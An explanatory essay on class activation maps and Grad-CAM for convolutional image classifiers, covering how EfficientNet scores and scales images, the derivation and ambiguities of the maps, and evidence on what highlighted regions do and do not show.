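# Class activation maps: what they show about an image classifier, and whether they can be compared across scaling methods

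## How does a convolutional network score an image, and how is it scaled up?

A class activation map is a heatmap showing how much each location in an image contributed to the score that a classifier gave to one class, such as "dog" or "chainsaw". *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique for convolutional neural networks. These networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, before a different design, the transformer, took over (Li, Adeli and colleagues, *Image Classification with CNNs*, Stanford lecture, 2025). Researchers use the maps to check what a classifier responds to, and sometimes compare maps from several classifiers to argue that one way of building or enlarging a network is better than another. Judging either use requires knowing how a convolutional network computes a score and what changes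 when engineers make it bigger.

Our example is EfficientNet-B0, a small network that Tan and Le designed in *EfficientNet* (2019) as the starting point for a family of larger ones. They trained it on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and it classifies 77.1% of the validation images correctly.

### From pixels to a 7×7 grid

The input is a photograph of 224×224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The network's basic operation is convolution, which Li and colleagues illustrate with a smaller, 32×32 colour image and a filter that covers 5×5 pixels in all three colours, and so has 75 learned weights. The filter slides over the image, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. The filter fits into 28×28 positions, so the result is a 28×28 grid of numbers, called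 a feature map or channel. A high number means that the patch of image at that position resembles the pattern in the filter. Six filters produce six feature maps, and the next layer's filters slide over all six at once. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to every number, because without it all the layers together would be equivalent to one linear operation.

The network learns the patterns during training. In the first layer they tend to be edges at some angle or contrasts between colours. In later layers they are harder to picture, but they often correspond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

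The size of the grid depends on padding and stride. Engineers usually pad the input with a border of zeros so that the filter does not shrink the grid at its edges. Moving the filter two cells at a time instead of one (a stride of 2) halves each side of the grid.

EfficientNet-B0 first applies 32 filters of 3×3 pixels at stride 2, which turn the 224×224 photograph into 32 feature maps of 112×112. Over the next seven stages, the grid shrinks to 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, while the number of channels rises from 16 to 320. A last convolution with 1×1 filters recombines the channels at each location to produce 1,280 feature maps, each a 7×7 grid. Because the network has halved the side of the image five times, each of the 49 cells corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels in the photograph. This grid is coarse enough that a bird's eye or a car's badge may take up a small part of one cell.

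### From the grid to a class score

The next step, global average pooling, replaces each feature map by the average of its 49 values. If $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of channel $k$ at cell $(x,y)$, the average is

$$F_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y).$$

The photograph has now become a list of 1,280 numbers. A single linear layer turns the list into one score per class. For class $c$ the layer holds a weight $w_k^c$ for every channel, and the class score, or logit, is

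$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k.$$

With 1,000 classes this layer has 1.28 million weights, about a quarter of the 5.3 million parameters in the network. (Linear layers normally add a constant per class as well. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero and report little or no effect on accuracy. They also write the pooling step as a sum, which changes only the scale.)

A class score can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities the network applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

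$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. A feature can therefore raise a class's score but lower its probability. Suppose there are three classes, and dog, wolf and cat have scores of 5, 4 and 1, which makes the probability of dog about 72%. If a patch of grey fur adds 1 to the dog score and 2 to the wolf score, the probability of dog drops to about 50%. A class activation map divides up the score, so a region highlighted on the map for "dog" can still make "dog" a less likely answer.

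Averaging discards position, so a strong response in the top left corner gives the same $F_k$ as an equally strong one in the bottom right. Just before the averaging, the network still has a separate value for each cell. The class score is computed from those values using only addition and multiplication by fixed weights, so it can be split among the 49 cells.

### How much of the image one cell depends on

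The receptive field of a cell in the 7×7 grid is the part of the input image that can influence the cell's value. In a deep network, it is much larger than the 32×32 square of pixels that corresponds to the cell's position.

Take filters of 3×3 at stride 1. A cell in the first feature map depends on 3×3 pixels. A cell in the second depends on 3×3 cells of the first, whose patches overlap and together span 5×5 pixels. A third layer makes it 7×7. Each added layer widens the field, and it widens it by more if earlier layers have already shrunk the grid, because neighbouring cells then lie further apart in the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a network with layers $1,\dots,L$, filter sizes $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

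$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i.$$

In EfficientNet-B0, a 3×3 filter on the 112×112 grid adds 2×2 = 4 pixels to the width of the receptive field, and a 5×5 filter on the 7×7 grid adds 4×32 = 128. Over the whole network the width comes to 851 pixels, nearly four times that of the photograph, so any pixel can in principle affect any of the 49 cells. This is ordinary for networks of the period. Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, and 1,507 for the deeper ResNet-152. EfficientNet's blocks also include "squeeze-and-excitation", which averages signals over the entire feature map, regardless of distance, and uses the result to reweight the channels (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting ResNets*).

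However, pixels in the receptive field do not all count equally. A pixel near the centre can affect the cell along many paths through the layers, while one near the edge has very few. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that, in simplified networks, influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. With $n$ layers, the curve's width grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to $n$. They also measured a real network for labelling street scenes, whose receptive field was 505 pixels wide. The region with appreciable influence was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. A cell therefore mostly reflects the image around it, but the region that influences it is several times wider than the square a heatmap colours for it, and has no sharp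 edge.

### Depth, width and resolution

With more computing power, an engineer can enlarge a network like B0 without redesigning it. Depth scaling repeats the layers in each stage more times. Width scaling gives each layer more filters and therefore more channels. Resolution scaling feeds the network larger images. The table shows how doubling depth, width or resolution changes B0, using Tan and Le's count of 18 layers, which treats a whole block as one layer. The last row shows their combined rule, which is described later.

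| Change to B0 | Layers | Final channels | Input side (pixels) | Map grid | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1,280 | 224 | 7×7 | 1 |
| Depth ×2 | 36 | 1,280 | 224 | 7×7 | about 2 |
| Width ×2 | 18 | 2,560 | 224 | 7×7 | about 4 |
| Resolution ×2 | 18 | 1,280 | 448 | 14×14 | about 4 |
| One compound step | about 22 | about 1,408 | about 258 | 9×9 | about 1.9 |

Of the three simple scaling methods, only increasing the resolution changes the class activation map's grid. Making the network deeper widens each cell's receptive field, while making it wider adds channels without changing the grid or the receptive fields.

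The last column follows from a count in *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (Dollár, Singh and Girshick, 2021). A layer with $w$ input channels and $w$ output channels applies $w$ filters at each of the $r^2$ positions on an $r×r$ grid. Each $k×k$ filter spans all the input channels, so it needs $wk^2$ multiplications per position. The layer therefore needs $w^2r^2k^2$ multiplications in total, and $d$ such layers need $d$ times as many. Width is squared because doubling it doubles both the number of filters and the number of channels each one spans. Resolution is squared because an image has two dimensions. Larger images need no extra parameters, because the same filters are applied at more positions.

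The count does not fit every layer in EfficientNet. Its blocks contain "depthwise" convolutions, in which each filter covers a single channel, so the number of multiplications grows with $w$ rather than $w^2$. This matters little because these convolutions account for a small share of the multiplications. In a block with 192 channels, which the network expands sixfold to 1,152, the 5×5 depthwise step takes 28,800 multiplications per position, while the two 1×1 convolutions around it take about 442,000.

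### The compound rule

Tan and Le found that each kind of scaling raises accuracy when used alone, and that the gains soon flatten. They proposed enlarging all three dimensions together, under the control of one number $\varphi$:

$$d=\alpha^{\varphi},\qquad w=\beta^{\varphi},\qquad r=\gamma^{\varphi},\qquad \alpha\beta^2\gamma^2\approx 2.$$

Here $d$, $w$ and $r$ multiply the depth, width and resolution of the starting network. The constraint has the same form as the formula for computation, so raising $\varphi$ by one roughly doubles the computation. A small search around B0 gave $\alpha=1.2$, $\beta=1.1$ and $\gamma=1.15$, and the product in the constraint is then 1.92. Keeping these constants fixed and raising $\varphi$ produced the larger networks in the family. The largest, B7, takes images 600 pixels wide, which makes its map grid 19×19, and reaches 84.3% accuracy with about 95 times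 the computation of B0.

They also tried the compound scaling rule on older networks, including ResNet-50. Quadrupling ResNet-50's depth raised its accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, while doubling its width gave 77.7% and doubling the resolution gave 77.5%. Compound scaling reached 78.8%, with slightly more computation than the other methods.

They explain the advantage with an intuition that a larger image spreads the same object over more pixels, so the network needs more layers to widen its receptive fields and more channels to register the finer patterns. Taken literally, the part about receptive fields looks shaky, because B0's receptive field of 851 pixels is already wider than an image at double resolution. It is more plausible for the smaller region within that field that has most of the influence. Comparisons across networks do not settle whether larger receptive fields improve accuracy.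 Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with receptive field size, with diminishing returns, but cautioned that the networks also differed in other ways. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) has a counterexample in Wide-ResNet-50-2 and ResNet-152, which are about equally accurate despite having receptive fields of 427 and 1,451 pixels.

The accuracy result has held up better than the exact scaling rule. Dollár and colleagues scaled B0 again with their own training setup and also found that enlarging all three dimensions gave better accuracy than enlarging any one of them. But the proportions hardly affected accuracy. A version that put most of the extra computation into width, with a little for depth and resolution, was about as accurate and ran much faster. Bello and colleagues called the compound rule sub-optimal even for EfficientNets, because it increases image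 size too quickly. They got a better trade-off between speed and accuracy by shrinking the input images without changing depth or width. In their experiments with ResNets, the better choice between depth and width also depended on training length. Scaling width worked better with 10 passes through the data, and scaling depth worked better with 350.

These figures don't show what a scaled-up network does differently with a particular photograph. To show that, Tan and Le printed class activation maps, which are a type of heatmap, from differently scaled versions of B0 side by side. Whether this comparison is evidence of anything depends on whether a heatmap can show which parts of an image produced a score, and whether heatmaps from networks with different layers, channels and grids can be meaningfully compared.

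## How is a class activation map computed?

EfficientNet-B0 computes a class score by averaging each feature map over its cells and then taking a weighted sum over the channels. Taking the weighted sum at each cell first and then averaging over the cells would give the same score. A class activation map is the grid of weighted sums before they are averaged.

### Splitting the score over the grid

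Substituting the formula for the average into the formula for the score, and swapping the two sums, gives

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y}f_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

Zhou and colleagues define the class activation map as the inner sum,

$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

The class score is the average of the map's 49 values. If the pooling sums instead of averaging, the values add up to the score: $S_c=\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y)$. The map leaves out any constant that the final layer adds for each class, as in the formula that Oh and Noh (2025) use in *Beyond Softmax*. The constant is the same for every image, so it has no location.

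The value $M_c(x,y)$ is also the score the final layer would give to class $c$ if all 49 cells held the same activations as cell $(x,y)$. The network in effect scores each cell separately and averages the results.

Once the network has processed the photograph, computing the map takes no extra training and only 49×1,280 = 62,720 multiplications per class. Each class has its own map because the classes share the feature maps but have different weights. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part.

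A grid of 2×2 cells with two channels is small enough to work out by hand. Writing grids row by row, with a semicolon between the rows, let the feature maps be

$$f_1=[4,\,0;\;0,\,0],\qquad f_2=[0,\,2;\;2,\,0].$$

Class A has weights (1, 0.5) for the two channels, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and class B has weights (0, 1). Both channels average 1, so the scores are $S_A=1.5$ and $S_B=1$, and softmax gives A a probability of 62%. The map for A is $1\cdot f_1+0.5\cdot f_2=[4,1;1,0]$, and the map for B is $[0,2;2,0]$. The maps average 1.5 and 1, which equal the class scores.

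### From cells to pixels

All of this is exact, but it applies only to the cells of the map grid. Setting the activations in the top left cell to zero would lower A's score by exactly 4/4 = 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, as the map predicts.

People view the map as a heatmap over a photograph, though, and the step from cells to pixels has no such guarantee. Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image and treat the pixels under each cell as the source of its value. Their intuition is that each channel responds to some visual pattern within its receptive field, so a feature map shows where that pattern occurs.

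The intuition is reasonable but incomplete, because the region that influences a cell extends well beyond the cell's own square. Painting over the 32×32 pixels under one cell would also change the activations in neighbouring cells, and the cell itself would keep whatever part of its value came from its surroundings. The score could therefore change by more or less than the map suggests, and the derivation puts no limit on the difference.

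### Different maps with the same probabilities

A second gap exists even at the level of cells. Adding the same amount to every class score does not change the softmax probabilities, but it can change the map greatly.

In the example, subtracting 1 from both classes' weights for channel 1 and adding 1 to their weights for channel 2 changes both scores by $F_2-F_1$ on any image, so every probability stays the same. (On this image the two averages are equal, so the scores also stay at 1.5 and 1.) But the weights for A become (0, 1.5), and its map changes from $[4,1;1,0]$ to $[0,3;3,0]$, so the top left cell goes from making the largest contribution to making none.

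Oh and Noh give the general rule that adding $\delta$ to every class's weight for channel $i$ adds $\delta f_i$ to every class's map. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that adding any one pattern to the maps of all classes leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the network's feature maps are fixed, that pattern must be a weighted sum of them. This restricts B0 little, because its 1,280 channels share a grid of only 49 cells. For a single photograph, someone could usually choose final weights that make the map show any pattern without changing the predictions on any image.

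The difference between two classes' maps is immune to this, because whatever was added to both cancels. A's map minus B's map is $[4,-1;-1,0]$ before the change and after it. Setpal and Liu call such differences ContrastiveCAMs, and show that they determine the probabilities. With average pooling and no added constants, and with $N$ cells in the grid, their formula becomes

$$P_c=\left(\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\big[M_c(x,y)-M_j(x,y)\big]\right)\right)^{-1}.$$

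Here the difference averages 0.5, which gives $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62% again. The difference map also solves the problem with grey fur, which raised the score for "dog" but raised the score for "wolf" by twice as much. Channel 2 has a similar effect. The two cells where it is active are positive on A's own map but negative on the difference map, which correctly shows that they lower A's probability.

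Setpal and Liu also conclude that if a cell is zero on all of a class's difference maps, that patch does not influence the prediction. This is true of the cell's activations, but not necessarily of the pixels underneath, which can act through other cells. Two networks with different feature maps can also produce the same probabilities but different difference maps. Suppose another network put channel 1's value of 4 in the bottom right corner. Pooling would give the same average, so the probabilities would be identical, but the difference map would point to the opposite corner. Subtracting maps therefore removes the ambiguity in one network's final layer, but does not make two networks' maps comparable.

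### Does weight decay settle the matter?

Most training setups include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among all the sets of weights that give the same probabilities, this penalty favors the one with the smallest sum, and there is exactly one such set. *A proof of convergence of multi-class logistic regression network* (2019) describes how to find it by subtracting, for each channel, the average weight over all classes from every class's weight. The University of Edinburgh's *softmax regression* notes similarly explain that, with two classes, a penalty of this kind leaves only one best setting of the weights.

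| Final weights | Weights for A | Weights for B | Map for A | A's map minus B's | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5) | (0, 1) | [4, 1; 1, 0] | [4, −1; −1, 0] | 2.25 |
| Shifted by (−1, +1) | (0, 1.5) | (−1, 2) | [0, 3; 3, 0] | [4, −1; −1, 0] | 7.25 |
| Centred on zero | (0.5, −0.25) | (−0.5, 0.25) | [2, −0.5; −0.5, 0] | [4, −1; −1, 0] | 0.625 |

The gradient of the training loss shows why real networks should end up near the last row. For one training image, the gradient for class $c$'s weight on channel $k$ is $(P_c-t_c)F_k$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the targets each add up to 1 over the classes, so each channel's gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes a channel's average weight over the classes. The average stays at its random initial value, and the average of 1,000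 random numbers centred on zero is typically about 30 times smaller than the numbers themselves. Weight decay slowly shrinks it further. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0001, each step removes one part in 100,000 of the average, so about 37% is left after 100,000 steps.

So a shift as large as the one in the example is unlikely to arise by itself in a network with 1,000 classes. The argument is weaker for a network with few classes, where the random averages are larger. It is also weaker for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, so the steps no longer cancel.

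The loss alone would not rule out large shifts. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that softmax removes any shift common to all scores, so training does not push shifts to relate systematically to image features. Similarly, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) observes that adding the same function of the image to every score can change the gradients with respect to pixels arbitrarily without changing the loss. This raises the question of why the gradients of trained networks look meaningful at all. Near-zero average weights may be part of the answer, since they keep any function shared by all the scores small.

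Weight decay makes the map definite, but it also determines what the map shows. Setpal and Liu's formulas imply that the map from centred weights equals the class's original map minus the average of all classes' maps. The map for "dog" therefore shows what favours "dog" over the average class, and most ImageNet classes are nothing like a dog. Grey fur would almost certainly count in favour of "dog" on such a map, even in a photograph where the only serious alternative is "wolf" and the fur makes "dog" less likely.

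Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016), in *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection*, give some indirect evidence of how often this matters. Using photographs of people performing 40 kinds of action, they placed one square window around the peak of the correct class's map and another around the peak of the map for the highest-scoring wrong class. On average, the area that the two windows shared was 64% of the area they covered together. This figure is hard to interpret because windows of a fixed size will overlap to some extent anyway, but it suggests that the two maps often highlight much the same place. Rosenfeld and Ullman attributed this to confusable classes looking alike. Softmax was not the cause, because they used a support vector machine instead.

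Oh and Noh tried to remove the ambiguity by training a second final layer that gives each class an independent yes-or-no output, which leaves no free shift. They drew boxes around the highlighted regions and counted how often the box matched the object when the correct class was known. On ImageNet, the match rate rose from 60.8% to 62.7% with ResNet-50 and barely moved from 59.5% with VGG-16, an older network. These small changes fit the idea that ordinary training leaves little shift to remove.

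Another of their tests gave much larger changes, in both directions. They multiplied photographs of cars by their maps, which darkens whatever the map does not highlight, and measured how far the model's output for the class fell. The new layer cut the average drop from 49% to 4% with ResNet-50 but raised it from 31% to 44% with VGG-16. It is hard to say how much of this is due to softmax, because the new layer was trained separately and the method discards its negative weights. Moreover, a map that highlighted the entire photograph would do very well on this test. A cleaner comparison would subtract the average map from the original network's maps and change nothing else.

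### Grad-CAM

The original class activation mapping method requires a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. B0 does, but many older networks do not. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers of AlexNet and VGGnet, add pooling and a new linear layer, and retrain the networks. In most cases, these changes lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by taking the channel weights from gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score rises as that activation increases, and software can compute it for any ordinary network, whatever comes after the feature maps. Grad-CAM averages the gradients for each channel over the $Z$ cells of the grid,

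$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)},$$

and uses these averages as weights:

$$L_c(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\right).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest alone.

On a network like B0, this brings back the original map. The proof takes three lines. The score is $S_c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c\sum_{x,y}f_k(x,y)$, plus possibly a constant, so its derivative with respect to any one activation is

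$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}=\frac{w_k^c}{Z}.$$

This is the same in every cell, so averaging over the cells changes nothing and $\alpha_k^c=w_k^c/Z$. Therefore

$$L_c(x,y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(M_c(x,y)\big).$$

Grad-CAM equals CAM divided by the number of cells, with the negative values removed. In the 2×2 example, the weights for A become (0.25, 0.125) and the map becomes $[1,0.25;0.25,0]$, a quarter of the original. Rescaling the map for display removes this constant factor. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks to which the result applies. For these networks, the displayed Grad-CAM and CAM heatmaps of the same class are identical, provided that both drop the negatives.

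The proof needs the feature maps that go directly into the pooling step. Selvaraju and colleagues also allow maps from earlier layers, though they found that these get progressively worse. With earlier layers, or with several layers after the feature maps, the gradient can vary from cell to cell. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ then summarises how the score responds to small changes in a channel, and in general the values of the map no longer add up to the score. (Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM instead multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, without averaging the gradients first.)

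Because Grad-CAM starts from the score before softmax, it inherits the ambiguity described above. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) compares this choice with taking the gradient of the probability, which a common shift does not affect. On a network ending in pooling and one linear layer, the channel weights would then be

$$\frac{P_c}{Z}\left(w_k^c-\sum_jP_jw_k^j\right).$$

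This subtracts an average of all classes' weights, with likelier classes counting for more. If only "dog" and "wolf" have non-negligible probability, the result is proportional to the dog map minus the wolf map. However, the whole expression shrinks towards zero when the network gives one class a probability near 1. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) replaces the single class score in Grad-CAM with a function of all the scores, also so that the other classes affect the map.

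Other variants combine the channels differently. Grad-CAM++ calculates the channel weights from higher-order derivatives, aiming to localise objects better and cover several objects of the same class in one image. Score-CAM masks the input image with each feature map in turn and weights the channel by the resulting change in the class score, so it needs no gradients. Eigen-CAM displays the first principal component of the feature maps, the pattern that accounts for the most variation among them, so the result does not depend on which class the user asks about.

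### From numbers to a heatmap

The values of $M_c$ go through several steps before they are printed as a heatmap. Draelos and Carin describe the usual procedure, which starts by setting negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step by arguing that negative locations probably belong to other classes, and they report that maps localise objects less well when the negative values are kept. After this step, the values no longer average to the class score, and a cell with strong evidence against the class looks the same as a cell with no evidence.

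Dropping negatives also makes the heatmap depend on which values fall below zero, whereas softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. With the original weights in the table, A's heatmap has a strong spot in the top left and two faint ones. With the shifted weights, it has two equally strong spots and nothing in the top left. With the centred weights, only the top left spot remains. Oh and Noh note that a large enough shift can make highlighted regions vanish. For instance, subtracting 2 from all four original weights turns A's map into $[-4,-3;-3,0]$, which leaves the heatmap blank without changing the probabilities.

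The next step rescales each map so that its values run from 0 to 1. A's original map, $[4,1;1,0]$, becomes $[1,0.25;0.25,0]$, and so would the same map with values a hundred times smaller. Every map with at least one positive value gets a spot of maximum intensity, however low the class score, which matters when heatmaps from two networks appear side by side. The order of the steps can also change the result. B's map under the shifted weights, $[-4,4;4,0]$, becomes $[0,1;1,0]$ if the negative value is set to 0 before rescaling. If it isn't, the map becomes $[0,1;1,0.5]$, and the empty bottom right cell appears moderately important.

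Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, which for B0 means going from 7×7 to 224×224. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells, so a point halfway between cells with values of 1 and 0.25 gets 0.625. This interpolation produces the heatmap's smooth, rounded blobs. The heatmap is still based on only 49 values, even though the blobs can seem to follow the outline of an object.

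Finally, the software converts the values to colours and lays them over the photograph. Red commonly stands for high values and blue for low ones, but the convention is not universal. In one figure, Selvaraju and colleagues use red for a high class score in the Grad-CAM panels and blue for evidence for the class in the panels made by covering parts of the image.

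## What is a highlighted region taken to show, and what evidence supports that?

People draw at least three conclusions from a red patch on a heatmap. One is that the object is there (localisation). Another is that the class score depends on that part of the image, so changing that part would change the score (reliance). A third is that the network uses the right concept, for example that it recognises boats by features that make something a boat.

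Take a photograph of a white boat on a lake, and three imaginary networks that all correctly answer "boat".

| Network | Heatmap highlights | Score falls most when you cover | Mistake on other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The water | The water | Misses a boat on a trailer |
| B | The boat | The water | Misses a boat on a trailer |
| C | The boat | The boat | Calls a white caravan a boat |

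Network A's map doesn't locate the boat, but it correctly shows which part of the image the score depends on. Researchers call such a map faithful. B's map looks better but is misleading. This can happen because a cell over the boat also takes in pixels from the surrounding water. C's map correctly shows both where the boat is and which part of the image the score depends on, but the network is responding to smooth white surfaces. The heatmap can't reveal this because it marks only a location, not the property that matters there.

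The three readings also need different tests. Testing localisation requires only an outline of the boat to compare with the highlighted region. Testing reliance requires changing the photograph and running the network again. Testing the concept requires other photographs, such as ones of white caravans and of boats on trailers.

When Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation maps, they claimed that the maps show what the classifier relies on. They wrote that their approach can highlight "exactly which regions of an image are important for discrimination". Their main experiment, however, tested how well the maps locate objects.

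### Finding objects without training on boxes

The experiment used ImageNet's localisation task, in which a program names up to five classes for a photograph and draws a box for each. It succeeds if one answer has the right class and a box that matches the marked one closely enough. (The area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together.)

Zhou and colleagues modified GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, in the same way as AlexNet and VGGnet, and trained it further using only class labels. They kept the parts of each map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

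| Method | Trained on boxes | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| Class activation maps, tuned choice of boxes | No | 37.1% |
| Class activation maps, one box per class | No | 42.9% |
| Gradients with respect to pixels | No | 46.4% |

The 37.1% error rate is close to AlexNet's 34.2%, but AlexNet was an older and weaker network. GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error rate about 10 percentage points below the 37.1%. The 37.1% also relied on a rule that drew a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third. Zhou and colleagues adopted the rule because it helped on the validation photographs, which come with marked boxes, so boxes influenced the method even though the network never trained on them. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe and colleagues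 (2020) object to this practice in general. They regard heavy tuning as implicit training on locations, and argue that some location labels are unavoidable.

The simpler method had a localisation error of 43.0% on the validation photographs, but some of those errors had nothing to do with the maps. In 13.2% of cases the right class was not among the network's five guesses, so no box could have succeeded. When the right class was there, the box was good enough about two thirds of the time. The maps don't account for all of this success, since ImageNet objects tend to be large and central and a box in the middle of every photograph would often succeed too. Still, this is decent evidence that the maps locate objects in ImageNet photographs.

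The same experiment shows that a more accurate classifier can have maps that locate objects less accurately. The original GoogLeNet had a lower top-5 classification error than the modified one (11.3% against 13.2%) but a higher localisation error (49.3% against 43.0%). Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher localisation error to the original's coarser map grid. Replacing average pooling with max pooling, which keeps only each channel's highest value, raised the classification error by 0.7 points and the localisation error by 2.3 points.

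Localisation works when the object predicts the class better than its surroundings do. Choe and colleagues use the example of ducks to show that it must fail otherwise. Suppose a patch of a duck's head makes "duck" 95% likely, a patch of water 60% and a patch of the feet 50%. Even a map that matched these probabilities exactly would rank the water above the feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet would also include the water, so no threshold gives the outline of the duck.

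*Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* (Kolesnikov and Lampert, 2016) found that boats and trains are consistently hard to locate using class labels alone. If trains always appear with tracks, the labels contain no information that separates the two. The paper's solution was to group the recurring patterns in the highlighted regions and ask a person which groups were background.

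*Background-aware Classification Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) points out that a tree trunk can help to identify a woodpecker. A map that includes the trunk may then explain the classification better, even though it gives a worse bounding box for the bird. Highlighted background is therefore not necessarily a sign of an error in the network or the map.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

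An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness, so it outlines the object in many photographs without using a neural network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) noticed that some popular explanation methods produce pictures much like an edge detector's. So they erased what a network had learned and checked whether its heatmaps changed.

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random ones in 17 steps, from the output back to the input. They recomputed the heatmaps at each step. In the second test, they trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Adebayo and colleagues compared these networks' heatmaps with those of networks trained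 on the correct labels.

Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients while tracing the score back to the pixels, produced almost the same picture even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that picture by a Grad-CAM map. Plain Grad-CAM passed both this random-weight test and a second test with shuffled labels, in which its maps became more fragmented.

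Passing is easy, and almost guaranteed for a class activation map, because its formula includes the final layer's weights. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would also pass, since new weights would give new noise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the first test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Adebayo and colleagues likewise present the tests as a way to rule methods out, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Grad-CAM's pass shows that it doesn't merely detect edges, but not that the highlighted regions are the ones the score depends on.

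There is also some doubt about how clearly Grad-CAM passed, because the result depends on the measure of change used. Adebayo and colleagues also used the structural similarity index, which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be partly because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often blank over large areas, which makes any two of them look alike.

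The formula for the class activation map suggests another reason. Suppose the final layer's weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The map's value at a cell then also has mean zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_k f_k(x,y)^2}.$$

In the earlier 2×2 example, where channel 1 is 4 in the top left cell and channel 2 is 2 in the next two, this gives $4\sigma$, $2\sigma$, $2\sigma$ and 0. The values largest in magnitude still tend to fall where the feature maps are strong, often on the object. About half the time the value there is positive, and the heatmap highlights the object even though the final layer has learned nothing. So a map can localise well mainly because of feature maps that all the classes share, without showing how the network distinguishes the classes.

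*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) gives further reason to choose the measure carefully. The rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was randomised and stayed there, so it couldn't show any effect of randomising the remaining layers. A measure of how well a map predicts the effect of changing the input began to worsen only from the second or third layer. A third measure, of how much the map changes when the input is altered slightly, barely changed.

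### The metal token

Heatmaps helped Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) find a shortcut in medical images, as reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems with pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the images from the two systems only by which system they came from gave an AUC of 0.861.

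A network could therefore score well by recognising the hospital. To test whether this was possible, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its class activation maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

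This is a good example of a heatmap suggesting something people might have missed. However, the map came from the network that identified hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia, so it showed that the token could reveal the hospital but not whether the pneumonia network used the token.

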